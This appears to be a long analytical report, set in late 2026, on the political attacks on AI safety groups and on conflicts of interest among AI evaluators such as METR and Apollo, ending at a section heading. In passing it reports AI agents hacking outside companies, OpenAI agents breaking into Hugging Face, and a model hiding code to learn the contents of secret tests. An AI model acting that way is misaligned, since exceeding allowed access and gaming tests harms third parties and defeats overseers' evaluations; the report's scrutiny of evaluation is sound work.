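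Amodei published an essay that month calling on the leading companies to slow down. *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk also called for a slowdown, after several episodes in which AI agents had hacked outside companies. Sacks and his co-hosts on the *All-In* podcast suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" connected with the coming elections and with the threat that open-source AI posed to the big companies.

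Trump joined the criticism on Monday 14 September. In posts on Truth Social, his own network, he called the warnings part of a "sick conspiracy", compared them to the Russia investigation and his impeachments, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Later that day he phoned Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles, and told the audience over the speaker that fears of an AI takeover were a "hoax". Trump had always favoured fast AI development, as Basu (2026) pointed out in *I am the Hoax Buster*, but he now took the warnings as an attack on himself.

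The Defense Department gave the campaign its slogan, "Americanism, not effective altruism", in a post on X. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian" (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused effective altruism of "sanctimonious rhetoric" that served to "strong arm the United States military into submission" (Forlini, 2026, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). Hegseth's complaint was about who sets the terms for military use of AI, and it has little to do with whether anyone's safety tests are sound.

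That week Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir, also blamed effective altruism for needless panic, as Kanchwala (2026) reported in *Attempted Coup*. On 16 September Sacks suggested that somebody had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation, according to Hallas (2026) in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*. A day later Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, described an organised effort by the administration to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

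In the week of 21 September, a memo by a political adviser to Trump began to circulate inside the White House. The adviser did not work there, so the memo was not a statement of policy, but Curi and Caputo reported that he had drafted it with Trump in mind. He wrote that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and that it put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". The mention of shrimp refers to a real discussion among effective altruists about whether shrimp can suffer. Under the heading "The Anthropic knot", he named Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the people who had built the movement's network. He also raised abortion, veganism and civil rights for "digital minds", but did not tie any of them directly to Amodei.

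### How METR came into it

Amodei brought METR into the dispute by naming it in his September essay. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the passage, in which he proposed that every frontier company give continuing, employee-like access to a team of embedded evaluators "such as METR". The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, and said that Anthropic would provide this access whether or not its rivals did.

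The proposal to use METR as a referee made it a political target, because it came from the man the White House saw as the leading doomer. On 14 September the commentator Kevin Bass called for a congressional investigation of what he called the "Anthropic Network". Bass (2026) argued that METR's funders hold so much Anthropic stock that METR cannot afford to see the company fail. He also wrote that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll", which is wrong because METR takes no payment for its evaluations. A more serious question is whether its donors' shares could influence it indirectly. The New York Post also attacked METR.

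The Foundation for Freedom Online, which campaigns against what it calls the "censorship industry", argued in *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (21 September 2026) that AI safety now looked like the early days of social media moderation. It said that experts who claim to care only about safety use government contacts, industry allies and pressure from the press to make themselves overseers of a new technology. It called METR "Anthropic's favored" evaluator, complained that METR's chief executive had advocated "fringe" positions like open borders, and noted that METR collaborates with RAND, which gets more than half its money from the federal government.

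The foundation's main example of someone who moved from one field to the other is Aviv Ovadya. In 2021 he sent Facebook's Oversight Board a list of ways to limit Trump's account short of a ban, such as a seven-day delay before each post appeared. Two years later he joined a committee that advised OpenAI on grants for public participation in AI rules. Ovadya did make that move, and a conservative who remembers 2021 has some reason to dislike it. But his work concerned who should set the rules for AI, while METR studies whether a model can break into a computer or copy itself. METR's findings on those questions don't restrict what anybody may say.

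METR also cannot take down a model the way moderators could take down a post. The comparison would be stronger if governments made embedded evaluators compulsory, as some proposals would. A private body funded by donations would then have some say over which models reach the public, and voters could not remove it. The foundation is right to ask who would hold such a body to account, whatever the politics of METR's staff.

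### Donors nobody elected

In the magazine Compact, William Thibeau of the conservative Claremont Institute wrote the most careful version of the argument about values. He says that people rightly love their own children more than strangers, and that duties to family and country have the same root. Effective altruists, he says, treat that preference as a defect because they believe every being that can feel has an equal claim on them, wherever and whenever it lives. Some extend this to 10^58 or more future beings, human and digital. He argues that someone who really believed this would have no special reason to side with America when its interests conflict with humanity's, and that people with such beliefs now fund and run companies on which American security depends.

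Thibeau counts $1.25 billion in grants from six funders aligned with the movement in 2025, a total that does not separate AI from other causes. The funding is likely to grow, as he notes that Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth once the company goes public. He wants Congress to make funder networks disclose their grants. He also wants suppliers to certify that AI systems sold to the government will carry out lawful orders, and the government to keep a right to audit them.

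Canopy Forum's *AI Regulation and the Risk of Ideological Capture* raises a similar worry, drawing on the law of religion. An earlier scholar had compared technology companies to churches, but those companies lacked the coherent ideology that a religion has. According to the article, AI companies now have such an ideology. American law limits what the state may do for a religion, but those limits don't apply to a group that isn't classified as one.

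Thibeau is right that impartial ethics and patriotism can conflict, as philosophers who hold the impartial view admit. The conflict matters less for testing than he suggests. A biological weapon built with an AI system's help would kill Americans along with everyone else, so a nationalist and an effective altruist both have reason to find out whether AI systems can help build one. A right to audit AI systems is also of little use without people who know how to test them, most of whom work for the companies, the government institutes or the groups that Thibeau distrusts. The disclosure he calls for would help whichever side is right.

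### Rules that favour incumbents

The argument about incumbents predates the September campaign, and publications on both the American right and left have made it, portraying Amodei as a rich man offering to write the rules for his own industry. In July, the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), from the right, charged that his doomsday fears "conveniently" crush his competition. The New Republic, on the left, mocked him for proposing that the government have power to block models it considers too risky while his company approached a valuation of $1 trillion.

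Raji had raised the same worry about licensing in 2023. Inspection would add a difficulty for open developers, because they let anyone download their models and so cannot withdraw one if an inspector later finds a problem. Requiring both inspection and the ability to withdraw a model would hurt open developers most, and Sacks and his co-hosts thought these were the rivals the big companies feared.

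In his posts, Trump asked why chief executives would seek regulations that could cripple their own companies. His question is hard to reconcile with the charge that Anthropic wants regulation in order to seize the market, since rules that crippled Anthropic would be unlikely to help it do that. The two complaints are consistent only if the rules would hurt every company but hurt the smaller ones more.

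Anthropic's conduct is weak evidence against the cynical reading that it wants only to burden its competitors. *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access before any law required it. A firm with that motive would be slow to take on the burden first, though it might do so gladly if it expected its own arrangement to become the model for everyone else's. Even a self-interested proposal can be a good one, just as a brake standard would benefit pedestrians as well as car makers with good brakes.

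### The cost of delay

The administration's main objection was that the safety movement would make America lose to China. The strongest version of this objection holds even if the danger is real. If advanced AI is as powerful as Amodei believes, the first country to get it may gain a lasting military and economic advantage. A pause by American companies would give some of that advantage to Chinese companies that had not paused, an outcome that people who fear AI should fear more than most people do.

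The strength of this objection depends on the kind of slowdown proposed. Forlini describes the idea Trump rejected as an international slowdown. Neither side would give up its position if China joined and outsiders could check its compliance, but otherwise the objection stands. The main issue is therefore verification, which a White House that thinks the danger is imaginary has no reason to work on.

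Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI companies, denied in *An open letter to David Sacks* that American regulation had anything to do with China closing the gap in AI. He accepted an American government report on Chinese AI and agreed that the gap was closing. He has a point about regulation, as Congress had passed no licensing law that could have slowed anyone down.

The safety movement's record on computer chips is also evidence against the charge that it opposes American interests. On the effective altruism forum, Luke Muehlhauser, the Open Philanthropy official whom Politico had written about, listed the export controls that keep advanced chips from China among the field's most concrete achievements. Meanwhile, some of the money on the other side went toward promoting chip sales. According to Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia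 chip sales to China?*, published in November 2026, someone had probably paid more than 80 influencers on X to push articles friendly to the AI industry. Some of the articles defended selling chips to China, and others attacked "AI doomers".

Muehlhauser's post leaves critics some reason for concern. He wrote that such progress came from dozens of people "toiling away mostly behind-the-scenes for years". He meant this as praise, but it is close to what Bordelon had described.

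The argument about delay applies to evaluators only where their work holds up a release. Testing a model while the company is still finishing it causes very little delay, but a rule that kept the model off the market until METR was satisfied could cause a long one. Sacks and his allies mostly treated testing, regulation and a pause as the same thing, as did some of their opponents.

### Who shares the worry

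Anthropic's leaders deny belonging to the effective altruism movement. Daniela Amodei told *Wired* in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology", and her brother has said in interviews that he is not a member. Amanda Askell, a philosopher who helps write the principles that guide the company's models, said effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization".

These denials are at best narrowly true. Scribner cites *Time*'s finding that Anthropic's early staff and funders had deep ties to effective altruism. Dario Amodei was also one of the first 50 people to sign the pledge of Giving What We Can, an effective altruist group whose members give away at least 10% of their income. But the memo also overstated Amodei's role by placing him at the foundation of the movement. Forlini traces it to Toby Ord and William MacAskill, the Oxford philosophers who started Giving What We Can in 2009.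 And effective altruism alone cannot explain the call for restraint, since Altman, Hassabis and Musk also made it.

The memo's caricature of the members has some basis. In a 2024 survey that Forlini cites, 70% of effective altruists leaned left, about 69% were male, and their average age was 32. But the belief that AI could destroy humanity is widespread, whatever its origin. Forlini reports a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans said that AI posed at least a moderate risk of doing so. Adelstein's remark that ordinary people do not share the billionaires' fears is therefore out of date.

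Forlini suggests that hostility to AI grew after the campaign against effective altruism began. She may be right, but a single poll cannot establish a trend. It also doesn't refute Sacks, who could attribute the 63% to successful propaganda. Polls measure how many people are worried, but the argument is over why they are worried and whether they should be.

Politicians did not divide along party lines either. Curi and Caputo describe AI safety as a bipartisan concern, but also quote a Democratic donor, an investor in an AI company, who called the movement's beliefs crazy and dangerous. On the right, in a *New York Times* profile quoted in emptywheel's *David Sacks and the Entire American Tech Stack Win!* (2025), former Trump adviser Steve Bannon called Sacks a quintessential example of ethical conflicts. In October 2026 Trump declared people who held out against AI "THE ENEMY". Writing in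 The New American, a magazine well to the right of most Republicans, Kyrylenko objected in *Trump Declares AI Holdouts “THE ENEMY” As Washington Targets Tech Critics* (2026) that technological ambitions do not override constitutional rights.

### From beliefs to findings

Much of the attack on METR relies on judging its results by what its people believe. The clearest example is the Foundation for Freedom Online's remark about open borders. A view on immigration has no bearing on whether GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its submissions to discover what the secret tests contained. OpenAI had every reason to object to that finding and could check it.

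A belief that AI will probably kill everyone is more relevant, because it concerns the subject of the test. It is a good reason to examine the work more closely, but it does not show that the work is wrong, just as Sacks's career as a technology investor does not show that he is wrong about China.

Critics also risk assigning people beliefs they don't hold. The memo's author did this when he moved from AI to shrimp to abortion, and critics on the left have done it as well. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* examines the work of Émile Torres, who groups effective altruism with transhumanism and several other philosophies as one dangerous ideology. It objects that Torres treats everyone who accepts one of these ideas as a believer in all the rest, although an effective altruist can worry about AI without being a transhumanist.

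Still, the more judgement the evaluators' conclusions need, the more their beliefs matter, and at present those conclusions need a lot. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI grants at Open Philanthropy, concedes most of this in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies may have trained their models to do well on the existing tests. Sceptics can dispute published scores regardless of who funded the work, but they have to take an opinion about secret data on trust, which makes it fair to ask what the evaluators believed beforehand. Cotra proposes publishing more of the evidence, which would answer Sacks better than denying that the evaluators belong to a movement.

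### From shared donors to coordination

Weiss-Blatt interprets her map of hundreds of organisations as showing a movement run from the top. Adelstein thinks it shows university labs, charities and blogs that use similar language without necessarily acting together. The map is consistent with both interpretations. If donors mostly back groups that already agree with them, as Open Philanthropy seems to have done at RAND, the groups would resemble one another even if they never spoke.

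The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism shows how hard it is to tell whether donors control the reporting they fund. It pays the salaries of reporters it places in newsrooms, and its largest donor is Open Philanthropy. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, presented connections of this kind as a story about Anthropic during the September campaign. An earlier Washington Examiner review, *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, found that the 2025 fellows wrote often about AI safety and regulation. But they also covered deepfakes, cheating, biased models and data centres' energy use, subjects that critics in 2023 accused the same donors of burying. Tarbell says that neither it nor its donors control what the fellows write. NBC News disclosed the funding when its fellow covered a dispute involving one of Tarbell's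 donors. The donors have clearly paid for more reporting on AI's dangers, but nobody has shown that they chose the stories.

People who fear AI also disagree in public, which weakens the theory that they are running a single campaign. Less than two weeks after Sacks described Coxon's resignation as orchestrated, Cotra warned that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" was premature. Gyges thought embedding METR at Anthropic was so inadequate that it looked like an attempt to evade oversight. In November, Williams argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (2026) that the movement had grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI.

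Payment for a particular message, or instructions that several groups followed, would be better evidence of coordination. Model Republic's account of the influencers comes closer to this than anything in Weiss-Blatt's research as Roytburg describes it, although the payments are inferred. One post disclosed that it was an advertisement and named Build American AI, a group connected to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, also published by Model Republic, Johnston (2026) argued in September that industry insiders and political groups were amplifying the attacks on AI safety. He conceded that the safety side has many well-funded groups and that any powerful interest deserves suspicion.

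Evaluators sometimes act together openly. Twelve organisations, including METR, belong to the AI Evaluator Forum, which published a letter in autumn 2026 on the conditions under which embedded evaluators should work, including that they be "meaningfully independent". Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, found that many of the members had grown with effective altruist funding and that the same names recurred on their boards. He makes an exception for a few, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology. Publishing a joint letter is not a conspiracy, but an official who reads it should not count the twelve members as twelve separate opinions.

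## The charge that evaluators are too close to the companies they test

Doubts about the evaluators' independence concern conflicts of interest, meaning financial, professional or personal ties that could bias an evaluator or lead a reasonable outsider to suspect bias. These doubts don't depend on any view about extinction. Someone who thinks AI will never kill anybody can still ask whether METR would tell the public if Anthropic broke a safety promise.

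SE Gyges, who writes the newsletter Very Sane AI, made the case against METR in September 2026. The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman extended it to the whole AI Evaluator Forum in November and followed up on 3 December with a close reading of the Forum's rules. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives also thought the existing groups were too closely tied to the top companies.

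### Who pays METR

METR is funded by donations and says it has never accepted funding from an AI company. Its first large sum came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. METR thanks more than a dozen other donors by name. Longview Philanthropy and the German organisation Effektiv Spenden, which pool money from many givers, belong to the effective altruist world. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes Jaan Tallinn's money, more or less belongs to it too. The Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the British government's AI Security Institute do not. Others, such as individual donors who work at the trading firm Jane Street, are harder to place.

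Coefficient Giving, the funder that critics mention most, is not among the named donors, and its documented links to METR are older or indirect. Under its former name, Open Philanthropy, it funded the Alignment Research Center while METR was still a project there. Gyges found that METR's recent funding included $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had paid for. He suspects that everyone involved expected the money to end up at METR, but admits he can't prove it. Even if all $10 million arrived in the six months when donors committed around $71 million to METR, it was about a seventh of the total.

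METR's list gives no amounts or dates, so an outsider can't work out what share of the budget comes from effective altruists. Some of these omissions may be deliberate. METR (2026) explained in February that its confidentiality policy covers funding and relationships with AI companies, and that staff sort such information into six levels, from public to "internally siloed". Donors often want privacy, and METR has to protect the companies' secrets. Still, a table of donors, amounts and years would settle much of this argument, and METR asks AI companies to disclose far more.

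Describing METR as "funded by effective altruists" was fair when it was part of the Alignment Research Center, but is only partly accurate now.

METR's free use of the companies' models is also worth money, since the companies normally charge for it by the token, a small unit of text. METR says it receives "significant" numbers of free tokens for evaluations, research and engineering, and Gyges thinks they are worth many millions of dollars. He accepts that METR would never resell them, but argues that a group that relies on a company's main product is not independent of the company.

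Tokens would make a poor bribe because METR's staff cannot keep them for themselves. METR's dependence on access is a more serious problem. It cannot study an unreleased model unless the developer agrees, and a developer that disliked one report could decline to take part in the next. METR could still test the model after release, as it did with three Chinese models without their makers' help. But it would lose access to material such as the raw chain of thought and the version without safeguards, which OpenAI supplied for GPT-5.6 Sol. This dependence seems more likely than METR's other ties to the companies to make an evaluator cautious, and cutting ties with Coefficient Giving would not reduce it.

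### Who pays Apollo Research

Apollo takes the opposite view of fees. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest*, published in November 2025, it argued that evaluators deserve fair pay and said it generally asks the organisations it works for to pay the market rate. Apollo stopped being a nonprofit two months later, so the policy predates that change. It did not say which companies had paid or how much.

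It also set out four rules. It refuses any fee that depends on the result and any work that would misrepresent its research. Apart from its contracts, it takes no grants or investments from organisations it tests or expects to test. Anyone with a financial interest in a company must stay out of that company's evaluation.

These rules are sensible and prevent the crudest problems, but a firm that wants to be hired again still has the ordinary incentive to please its client. Apollo's monitoring tool, Watcher, could add another incentive, since a frontier company that bought it would be Apollo's customer as well as the subject of its tests.

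Much of Apollo's early money came from effective altruists, but the effective altruist label no longer describes the whole company.

Critics concerned about money should arguably have started with Apollo, which took a grant directly from Open Philanthropy and asks AI companies for money, but Amodei had proposed METR as the referee.

### The Anthropic shares

Kevin Bass's widely shared post contains the fullest version of the shareholding argument. Bass wrote that Moskovitz had put his Anthropic stock into the Good Ventures foundation, where it had grown from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months and now made up most of the portfolio. He described Good Ventures as the main funder of the groups around Anthropic and argued that if the company failed, many of METR's funders would fail with it.

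A New York Times article of 19 November, which Jacobine (2026) quotes in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, supports the first part. It described Moskovitz as one of Anthropic's earliest investors and a former non-voting observer on its board. It valued his stake, by then held in a nonprofit, at "billions". The couple's spokesman, Mike Levine, declined to name the nonprofit, so the article confirms neither Bass's exact figure nor his claim about Good Ventures.

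Bass's figure is plausible, though, and probably the right order of magnitude. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025, when $500 million would have bought about 0.8% of it. By the summer of 2026 Anthropic's valuation was approaching $1 trillion. That stake would be worth about $7.7 billion at a valuation of $950 billion, and about $12 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation of Anthropic's stock market debut. These estimates are somewhat high, because Anthropic has issued new shares since March 2025 and the nonprofit may have sold some of its own.

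That is a lot of money even for Moskovitz and Tuna, who had given more than $4 billion through Coefficient Giving by late 2025. A group that depends on their grants would be poorer in the long run if Anthropic collapsed. Moving the shares to a charity does not change this, since the charity's grantees would still benefit from a higher share price.

The next step of the argument mostly fails for METR. Pew, Packard and the British government would keep operating if Anthropic's shares fell, and an evaluator that gets little or nothing from the shareholder doesn't lose its budget when the shares lose their value. The RAND money is the exception, but it seems too small a part of METR's funding to support Bass's claim of dependence.

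Bass could have found better examples on METR's own list. When Anthropic announced its first big funding round in 2021, it said that Tallinn had led the round and that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had taken part. METR thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn largely finances, and Schmidt Sciences. Investing in 2021 does not prove that either man still held a stake in 2026, and Schmidt's fortune came from Google anyway. But a full account of the donors' interests in Anthropic would cover all the early investors, not only the one with the closest ties to effective altruism.

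Bass's theory also implies opposite biases, so a mild report and a frightening one would both confirm it. He says that METR must protect Anthropic, which would make its findings too mild, but also that alarm about AI increases demand for evaluators, which would make their findings too harsh. Moskovitz himself told the Times that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down, which would be odd if his charity needed Anthropic's growth above all.

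The argument would be stronger if it were about selection, as with the Horizon fellows. Wealthy people who invested in Anthropic because they trusted its founders may also prefer to fund evaluators who trust those founders. Gyges and Bak-Coleman come closer to making this argument than Bass does, and the donor lists cannot rule out such a preference.

The shares will matter more in future. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) values the gifts pledged by Anthropic's co-founders at $112 billion at the offering price. Anthropic also plans to place 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the same valuation, in a public benefit fund. Many employees will become millionaires, though they cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

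METR has prepared for some of this criticism. It once said it was open to gifts from AI company staff, other than senior decision-makers, provided they made up less than half its funding. It now refuses all donations made by frontier AI company employees or at their direction. The rule doesn't clearly cover an employee's gift to a pooled fund such as Longview, which might then decide on its own to fund METR. METR should probably close that gap before the spring.

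### Marriages, offices and job moves

The personal ties are easier to document than the financial ones. The most discussed personal tie concerns METR's investigation of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

| Tie | Company | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| A lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation | OpenAI | Curi |
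| METR works in Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts AI company staff, and some METR employees have "strong social ties" to company employees | Several | METR, quoted by Gyges |
| Holden Karnofsky, a former head of Open Philanthropy whom METR thanked in early work, is employed by Anthropic and married to its president, Daniela Amodei | Anthropic | Gyges |
| Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and worked on its Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI | OpenAI | Bak-Coleman |
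| An Anthropic employee left for METR in 2026 | Anthropic | Curi |
| A METR evaluator discussed a job with Anthropic while assessing the company | Anthropic | Bak-Coleman |
| Luke Hewitt advised OpenAI on persuasion risks, then co-wrote a report evaluating GPT-4o for Transluce, another evaluator | OpenAI | Bak-Coleman |

Some of these ties matter much more than others. Karnofsky's documented connection to METR is a note of thanks and a former job at a funder, though his marriage looks bad in a diagram of these ties. Ajeya Cotra, formerly of Open Philanthropy, is now on METR's technical staff, which ties METR to a donor and not directly to a company.

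Christiano's case is harder because he co-founded the organisation in which METR began, and his spouse investigated OpenAI before he joined the board of its foundation. METR's spokesperson replied that he joined after the investigation had ended. That partly answers the charge, but recruiting a board member usually takes time, so it would be more useful to know when his talks with OpenAI began.

Moves from a company to an evaluator are probably less worrying than moves in the other direction. Someone who has left OpenAI knows where to look for problems and may not want to flatter a former employer. Any shares they still hold would be a problem, but the evaluator can require them to sell or keep them from working on tests of that company. Someone at an evaluator who hopes to be hired by a company has more reason to please it, because the company decides whether they get the job.

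### The comparison with financial auditors

Gyges's most serious objection is that METR could not meet the standard the law sets for accountants. An auditor who had lived with or dated the people whose books they were checking would have to withdraw, as would an auditor whose boss had that kind of history with the client's managers. He thinks such rules might require METR to recuse itself from evaluating Anthropic altogether.

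He is largely right about personal ties. American rules restrict close family links between auditors and the people who prepare a client's accounts. They also bar a firm from auditing a listed company for a year if an audit team member leaves to become the company's chief executive or head of finance. METR has its own policy, but nobody outside METR can enforce it.

METR is stricter than the accounting profession about money, though less strict about friendships. Companies pay their financial auditors directly, whereas the auditor Gyges describes as scandalous gets paid "with the same money you did". Arthur Andersen earned tens of millions of dollars a year from Enron while it approved Enron's accounts.

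The other difference is that METR has no legal backing. An auditor's signature has consequences under securities law, and bank supervisors can punish a bank, but METR can only write reports. It also has about 35 employees, by the count Gyges cites, while Anthropic has thousands. Gyges thinks Amodei's comparison with bank supervision is so misleading that METR is complicit in not correcting it. This criticism is fairer to Amodei, but it is unfair to METR, which has told readers more than once that its tests are not audits or formal oversight.

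People in the field concede much of this criticism. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) argued that current AI assessments lack features that are standard in established auditing, and one of its co-authors runs governance at Transluce. Apollo drew partly on auditing practice in other industries for its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

Gyges proposed that METR hire an accounting firm to publicly review its conflicts of interest. The review would be cheap for an organisation with METR's funds, and more convincing than anything METR could say about itself.

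### The evaluators' defence

METR's first defence is that it refuses company money. Its conflict-of-interest policy also commits it to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest. If AI companies paid a large commercial firm to evaluate them instead, that would bring back the financial conflict METR avoids. Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it, and Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that when the company announced this, it also said pooled or government funding would be better.

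Under the criteria Anthropic set out in October, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they test and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture arguably meets these criteria despite its fee, because one contract is a small part of its business. METR easily meets the financial criteria but less easily meets the operational one, because a handful of companies control the models it most wants to study.

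A pooled fund would help with the problem of fees. An article in Tech Policy Press proposed that frontier companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, because philanthropy was too unpredictable and too small to support the field. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, would start the fund, so it would do little to answer the charge that evaluators are too close to the companies unless someone else chose the evaluators.

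AI companies and safety officials also told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the companies are well suited to testing models. This is true, and it explains most of the ties in the table. If METR excluded everyone with a friend at Anthropic, it might struggle to find people qualified to interpret its results.

But a small field is a reason to have good rules, as in medicine. Heart specialists often work with drug companies, and guideline panels still want their knowledge. Under the American Heart Association and American College of Cardiology rules that Bak-Coleman describes, a panellist with a relevant tie may join the discussion but cannot vote on the recommendations that the tie affects. The rules also cover ties to a competitor of the company whose product is under review. METR could similarly let a recent OpenAI employee explain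 OpenAI's systems to the team while other people write the conclusions.

Bak-Coleman expects the evaluators to reply that the billionaires have given their stakes to charity and the former employees have sold their shares. He says this misses the point because he objects to the structure and how it looks. He asks readers to imagine that the companies were BP and Shell, that a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" stood between them and their inspectors, and that staff moved freely among all three.

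The comparison shows why the arrangement looks bad, since most people would distrust those inspectors without waiting to learn the donors' motives. It is weaker evidence of actual bias. He also mentions tobacco, but Philip Morris itself paid for the foundation in that example, and METR takes no cash from the companies it tests. The investors in his oil story presumably want more oil, whereas Moskovitz has publicly asked Anthropic to slow down. Establishing whether METR's reports favour anyone would require examining the reports themselves.

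### METR's own test, applied to the job talks

Bak-Coleman quotes a test that METR's policy sets for its staff. Staff write down the full details of a possible conflict of interest and what the person involved contributed to the assessment, then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read all of it would have "materially less trust" in the result.

The evaluator who discussed a job with Anthropic is a good test case because METR disclosed the talks itself. The talks took place during work on *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which METR published two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for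 eleven weeks, holding about fifteen interviews and studying internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate.

Someone who ran interviews or decided how to weigh conflicting evidence had many chances to influence the conclusion, while someone who checked the charts had few. Total staff time was so limited that it would have been hard to give anyone on the core team an unimportant part.

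It isn't obvious which answer Anthropic would have preferred, since investors might have liked a company that was improving twice as fast and regulators might not have. But someone who hopes to work at Anthropic can avoid annoying the company without knowing which answer it prefers. The conclusion also left a lot of room for judgement, as METR said it would not be surprised if the rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the old one. Readers couldn't repeat the reasoning because Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

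A defender of METR could say that colleagues shared the work, and that one person could not have moved such a wide estimate far. That defense would be more persuasive if the evidence were public. A reasonable outsider would probably have materially less trust in the assessment, so the tie fails METR's test, though perhaps not by much.

Failing the test means that METR should have reduced the conflict if it could and disclosed whatever was left, not that the conclusion was wrong. METR did disclose the conflict, which is more than many organisations would do. The obvious way to reduce it was to take the person off the assessment once the talks began, as American accounting ethics rules require when an auditor is discussing a job with a client. If METR narrowed the person's role instead, readers would need to know how.

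### The Forum's conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum has tried to set rules for the whole field. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance*. On 18 September 2026, four days after Bass's post, the Forum published its open letter on embedded evaluators. More than 100 people signed at first, and the number later passed 200. They included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, but also Joy Buolamwini, who had warned in 2023 that talk of extinction would draw attention away from present harms. Several signatories run evaluators and so have an interest in how companies choose them.

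The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) has five conditions:

- Evaluators must be "meaningfully independent". They should keep editorial control, and disclose and reduce conflicts of interest. No frontier company should own or govern them or have other significant business with them, and their pay must not depend on their findings.
- Companies should bring in several evaluators with different expertise and let them say where they disagree.
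- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and access. Companies may redact only to protect a short list of interests, and only within a time limit.
- Companies must not retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators need funding that will survive such findings.
- Evaluators should get the same access as a company's own highly privileged employees.

The letter answers part of the objection well. The ban on other significant business would apply to Apollo if it sold Watcher on a large scale to a company it was testing. The fourth condition addresses, at least in principle, the pressure that comes from wanting to be invited back. But the signatories did not mention donors who hold shares in the companies, and they covered marriages, friendships and job moves only through the general duty to disclose and reduce conflicts. Their call for several evaluators also helps less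 if those evaluators share funders and staff. Rajiv Dattani, for example, sits on METR's board, was once its chief operating officer, and was a founding adviser to Transluce.

The signatories pointed to a longer standard, AEF-1, which the Forum had published in December 2025 and METR had used for its Frontier Risk Report. Bak-Coleman found several gaps in its 19 pages. Evaluators must state whether anyone on the team "simultaneously" works for the company under test or a direct competitor. Someone who left the company last month or is negotiating a job there can truthfully answer no. METR's November assessment recorded "No" for this reason. Scientific journals usually ask about the past as well, and PNAS asks about the previous four years.

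AEF-1 also does not expressly bar a rival of the company under test from controlling the evaluator, though it bars the company itself from doing so. Anthropic invested in the interpretability company Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026. If Anthropic still owns the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would allow Goodfire to continue the work. Bak-Coleman says that nothing public shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

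He is somewhat harsh on the standard as a whole. AEF-1 also contains a general duty to disclose relevant conflicts, and METR did disclose the job talks even though no question on the checklist covered them. The gaps matter when an evaluator does not want to be honest, and the Forum could close most of them with a page of text borrowed from a medical journal.

Under the letter's terms, the companies would still choose their evaluators, and Gyges's point that Anthropic could send METR home would still apply unless a contract or a law prevented it. The signatories called for conditions like theirs to be codified and enforced, but evaluators have no power to do this themselves.

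## Do the evaluators' findings show a bias?

Donors and friendships can explain why an evaluator might be biased, but finding out whether it is requires reading what it published. An alarmist lobby would tend to overstate AI's abilities and dangers and be reluctant to publish anything reassuring. A captured auditor would tend to approve the companies' safety claims and keep quiet about their failures. A result is evidence against either charge only if a group biased in that way would have been less likely than an honest one to publish it.

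### The trial with experienced programmers

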